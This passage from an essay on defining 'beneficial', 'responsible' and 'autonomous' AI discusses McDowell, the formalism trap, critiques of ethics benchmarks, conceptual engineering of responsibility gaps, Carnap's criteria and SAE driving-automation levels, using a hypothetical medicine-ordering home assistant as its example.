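Some philosophers read John McDowell as claiming more generally that no purely factual description picks out exactly the cases to which a thick word applies. On that view, someone who did not understand why people praise responsible conduct could memorise every past example and still misjudge a new one. Suppose the rules for a responsible assistant cover wrong orders, late orders and hidden fees, and a pharmacy offers the assistant a discount in exchange for the woman's medical history. No rule forbids the deal, but most people would call it irresponsible.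 The drafter can add a clause forbidding it, but only because he already understands "responsible" without the formal definition.

However, a formula can include evaluations as well as facts. London and Heidari's includes a person's considered values and a minimum for each basic capability, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula for blameworthiness includes N, the extra cost at which an agent would be fully excused. McDowell's argument counts much less against these formulas than against the audit definition, since they can keep the evaluative part of the word, though only if somebody supplies the evaluation.

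### The formalism trap

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, criticise how computer scientists define fairness. Programmers rely on abstraction, ignoring most details of a component and attending to its inputs and outputs. Selbst and colleagues argue that this habit can make technical remedies for unfairness ineffective or even dangerous once people use them in society. One of the five traps they describe, the formalism trap, is to assume that a mathematical definition captures the full meaning of a social concept such as fairness, when that meaning can depend on procedure and context and remain open to dispute.

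Definitions of benefit can have the same problem. Suppose two companies each start a delivery service that gives every villager a better option and removes none. The first company asked the villagers what they wanted, while the second ignored their objections. London and Heidari's formulas compare people's options before and after, so the result is the same for both companies unless being ignored pushes someone below the minimum for affiliation. Many villagers would still think that only the first company had treated them well.

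Selbst and colleagues describe a portability trap, in which people move a solution from one social setting to another where it does not fit. George Mason University's *Fairness and Abstraction*, a set of course slides on their paper, gives the example of light bulbs and generators developed in France that failed in West Africa. The slides warn that labelling code "fair" encourages people to reuse it without checking the new setting. Similarly, if the assistant earned the label "beneficial" in a town with six pharmacies, that would be poor evidence that it is beneficial in a village with one.

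Selbst and colleagues recommend that designers focus more on process than on finished solutions, and that they include people in what they model. Formal definitions are compatible with including people. London and Heidari's model has a variable for social conditions, and they cite Selbst and colleagues in hoping that it will help designers anticipate "ripple effects" on people's rights and well-being. The focus on process is harder to formalize. A rule could require a company to consult its customers before every change, but the company could comply by sending out a form that nobody reads.

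### The argument against ethics benchmarks

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue that nobody can build a benchmark for ethical AI. A benchmark is a set of test cases with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Their main example is the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game in which players decide who should survive an unavoidable car crash. A developer could score a self-driving car by how often it agrees with the average player.

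LaCroix and Luccioni object that the game records what people say they want a car to do, which does not establish what a car ought to do. Moral dilemmas also have no set of correct answers to score a car against, because philosophers use them to bring out conflicts between theories and intuitions. A company could still advertise a high-scoring car as more ethical than its competitor's and gain unearned trust.

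LaCroix and Luccioni's more general objection is that a benchmark needs a correct answer for each case, so developers who offer an ethics benchmark assume moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. Philosophers have long disputed this view. Emotivists think moral claims express attitudes, and error theorists think all such claims are false. LaCroix and Luccioni take no side, but they deny that developers may take realism for granted. They add that even if realism is true, a machine will encounter rare situations that no set of examples includes.

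These arguments do not establish that a benchmark is impossible. Doubt about moral realism shows only that correct answers may not exist. Rare situations are a problem for every benchmark. A test of 1,000 medicine orders cannot cover every possible order, but it can still show that an assistant often buys the wrong tablets. LaCroix and Luccioni reply that a moral mistake can do more damage than a lost game of chess. That is a good reason to draw weaker conclusions from a score, but not to stop testing.

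One proposal is that developers talk about values instead of ethics, and state which values they mean and whose they are. It treats alignment as a problem of delegation. A person hands a task to a machine that may have the wrong objective or may have information she lacks, and the people who delegate may want different things. A company that makes a home assistant might report that the assistant followed the user's wishes about refusing medicines in 97 of 100 tests. A doctor could then object that medical advice should have counted for more, which would be hard to do if the company had reported only an ethics score of 97.

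LaCroix and Luccioni call values "unambiguously relative" and think this approach avoids the assumptions behind ethics benchmarks. But a moral realist can hold that some values are mistaken. Few people would accept an assistant just because it was perfectly aligned with a fraudster's values, so a company that names the values still has to defend them.

### The case for formal models

London and Heidari defend mathematical models partly because anyone who builds one must specify exactly what they mean. The older woman in the earlier example gained a better way of living with her daughter, but could no longer stay in her own flat after the local shop closed. A company might write that the assistant had expanded her choices. To apply the model, it would have to list her options before and after, including the flat she lost. Ordinary prose could also include the flat, but it would be easier for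 a careless or self-interested writer to leave it out.

Formal definitions can also help people see what they disagree about. In the earlier example, the pharmacist who skipped a check had a blameworthiness of 0.04 with N = 10 and 0.06 with N = 20. If her employer uses N = 10 and the woman's daughter uses N = 20, they can agree about the risk and still disagree about how much inconvenience excuses her. More data on wrong orders would not settle that disagreement. But they might argue about N and never notice that the formula has no variable for the pharmacist's professional duty.

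Another defence is that several exact concepts can replace one vague word. A court could use one concept of responsibility to decide who pays, and an engineer could use another to find weak points in the ordering system. Gallie considered a similar suggestion about his championship, that if one team is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, perhaps they are not competing. He answered that both claim to be playing the same game as it should be played. Splitting "responsible" into several technical terms may leave a similar dispute, because companies will still want to use the old word in their advertisements. Splitting a word works best where nobody cares which of the new concepts keeps the old name.

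London and Heidari claim less for their model than its formulas might suggest. They warn in a footnote that readers may be tempted to turn it into software that checks compliance automatically. They do not currently intend that use, and expect it to raise serious ethical and technical problems. They offer the model as a common dictionary for experts in AI and in ethics. People who use a dictionary still have to judge the case in front of them, so this limited purpose answers much of the worry about the formalism trap. It would also weaken a company's claim, based on the model, that its assistant is "mathematically certified beneficial".

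### Choosing a concept of responsibility

Himmelreich and Köhler (2022), in *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering*, ask which concept we ought to have, whereas sceptics and formalisers mostly ask whether a definition preserves the one we already have. Their approach, conceptual engineering, developed partly from Carnap's explication. They apply it to responsibility gaps, whose existence depends on what responsibility requires. There are gaps if responsibility requires strong control over the machine, as Matthias assumes, but not if it is enough that people start, supervise and manage the machine, as the philosopher Sven Nyholm proposes.

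Himmelreich and Köhler would choose between these concepts by comparing how well each one does the work we need from "responsibility". They list six functions:

- Ledger: keeping a moral record of what counts for or against a person
- Answerability: identifying who must explain what happened
- Communication and education: teaching people moral norms and including them in the moral community
- Desert: identifying who deserves praise, blame, reward or punishment
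- Incentive: giving people a reason to behave well
- Compensation: deciding who pays for damage

They argue that supervision serves these functions at least as well as strong control does. Parents may have to answer for what a small child does even if they could not control it. Whoever supervises a machine can also retrain it, so blaming that person gives an incentive to someone who can change how the machine behaves.

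Himmelreich and Köhler's argument is weakest on desert. They give the example of an adult who robs a bank with a child and deserves blame when the child badly hurts a bystander, and another of someone who presses a button on a machine that has a small chance of killing a person and no other use. Both people had already done something wrong. A careful operator has done nothing wrong when her well-tested assistant makes an unforeseeable error, so the examples do not show that she deserves blame. They suggest that we might revise the concept of desert too, but the operator could fairly reply that changing a definition does not make her guilty. Their comparison better supports having two concepts, one based on supervision for deciding who explains and pays, and a stricter one for blame.

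Other philosophers disagree about how far this kind of redesign can go. In *The distinction between generic and specific concepts*, van de Poel argues that people can design specific concepts, but that designing generic ones, which have no clearly defined function, is problematic for practical and normative reasons. Responsibility looks generic because it has at least six functions, whereas "the person who must read the assistant's warnings" looks specific enough to design. Van de Poel thinks people can still change generic concepts indirectly, by changing the wider set of concepts they belong to.

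Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, argue that philosophers who study technology often want to adapt a concept so that it keeps its old function in new conditions, rather than improve it. By that standard, closing the gap would not be enough to justify a new concept of responsibility. Under the new concept, a woman whose assistant sent the wrong tablets should still be able to get what she could have expected after a pharmacist's mistake, such as an explanation and compensation.

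### Three definitions against Carnap's criteria

The scores below are rough judgements of how well definitions of the three words meet each of Carnap's four criteria, from 0 (fails the criterion) to 3 (meets it well).

| Definition | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial: London and Heidari's meaningful benefit | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Responsible: Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
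| Autonomous: Bertschinger and colleagues' measure A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

London and Heidari's definition preserves the ordinary difference between a convenience and a real improvement in someone's life. It departs from ordinary usage in assessing options, so a woman can benefit from an opportunity she never takes up, although many people would say she had gained nothing. It is not fully exact, because some of the formulas do not match the explanations. It is fruitful in that the same few concepts also help to define coercion, deception and exploitation, though it has produced few general laws. It is far from simple, since London and Heidari introduce nine symbols before they define benefit.

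The formula does not set the minimum for each basic capability. These minimums apply to everybody, so a legislature or another accountable public body should set them. The woman herself has to say what she values. If dementia prevents this, somebody with legal authority to act for her must judge what she would have wanted.

Blameworthiness resembles everyday blame in that it rises with the avoidable risk and falls with the cost of avoiding it. The resemblance is weaker where duty matters, because the formula ignores duty and can therefore assign more blame to a neighbour than to a pharmacist. The probabilities, the costs and N determine exactly one answer, which takes a line of arithmetic for each alternative. The formula is also fruitful, since it explains how each fisherman can have a good excuse for overfishing while the group does not. The main value judgement it leaves open is how far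 the cost of avoiding a risk excuses someone. A court or a professional regulator would have to decide that for pharmacists, since both the pharmacy and the injured customer have an interest in the answer.

The measure A gives the copier 0, as we might expect for a device that only follows its surroundings, but it gives a clock the highest possible score for a device with two states. A therefore gets one point for similarity. It is exact once the system, its surroundings and the probabilities are fixed. The formula is a single subtraction, though estimating the probabilities may require a long record. A has also led to a theorem about the boundaries of individuals and to experiments on learning programs. It contains no obvious value judgement, but somebody must decide whether the daughter who approves orders is part of the system. A regulator who wants to know what the software does by itself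 should exclude her. Somebody must also decide how much autonomy is acceptable, and for the woman's groceries that should be the woman herself.

Adding up each row would be misleading, because how much each criterion matters depends on the purpose. A biologist looking for the boundary of an organism may not care that A is unlike the everyday idea of autonomy, but a newspaper reader would care a great deal.

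### What adoption would require

Philosophers have also argued about whether anyone can change what a public word means. In *There is no dilemma for conceptual engineering*, Koch (2020) replies to Max Deutsch, who is sceptical, that changing meanings is no less feasible than other normative projects people already pursue. This is modest encouragement, since many such projects take decades and some fail. A definition of "beneficial", "responsible" or "autonomous" would need at least four things to be useful outside academic papers.

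The people who use a formal definition would have to agree on its purpose. An insurer deciding who pays after a wrong delivery and an engineer trying to prevent the next one need different definitions of responsibility. If they adopt the same one without discussing what it is for, each is likely to reject it the first time it produces a result they find inconvenient.

They would also need inputs that somebody can measure. A pharmacy can calculate most of what blameworthiness requires by comparing error rates for checked and unchecked orders and timing the checks. London and Heidari's model strictly requires a list of every way of living open to a woman, which nobody can produce. A company could instead ask her about five or six realistic options before she buys the assistant and again a year later, though it should describe the result as an estimate. For A, the assistant's logs may supply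 enough data, provided they also record what was happening around the assistant.

An official body would have to maintain the definition. If the daughter approves a standing list of forty items once a month, the body must decide whether that counts as approval of each order, publish its decision and date the new version. The company that sells the assistant should not have the final say. A committee of engineers may be well qualified to write the rest of the definition, but it should not decide the minimum acceptable level of health or family contact.

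Reporters would need to state each definition in one sentence. For benefit, they might write "The assistant gave her a better way to live, by her own standards, and took away nothing she valued as much." For blameworthiness, "A short check would have cut the risk of a wrong delivery from 10% to 2%" is more informative than a score of 0.06. The measure A, for autonomy, has no good one-sentence version. "The assistant's last order helps to predict its next one" is roughly accurate, but no reader would recognise it as an explanation of "autonomous", so a reporter would do better to write that the assistant buys without asking.

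### The example of driving automation

SAE International's levels of driving automation meet several of these conditions. They have a clear purpose, to give engineers and regulators a common vocabulary, and an established organisation maintains them. SAE published the levels in 2014 and revised them in 2016, 2018 and 2021. The American road-safety regulator adopted them in 2016. They also have a very short form, a number from 0 to 5.

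Seven years after the first version of the levels, Fernández Llorca still found people using "autonomous" and "automated" interchangeably, and lawmakers and other speakers still disagreed about which levels count as "autonomous". These examples involve experts and lawmakers as well as the public, but they do not show whether drivers would have been more confused without the levels.

The success has been limited partly because SAE controls its own document but not the names that carmakers give their products. The driver who stopped watching the road in 2018 had switched on something called "autopilot". A level is also hard to check, because it depends on what the manufacturer intended. And a driver who doesn't already know the scale can't learn from the label "Level 2" what she most needs to know, which is that she must keep watching the road.

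The levels have been more useful to people who read the definitions. An engineer or lawmaker can use them to specify whether a person must supervise the car or only be ready to take over, which is unclear from the word "autonomous" alone. A similar scale could help a regulator compare home assistants, but a customer would learn more from the label "Buys medicine without asking you first" than from "Level 5".
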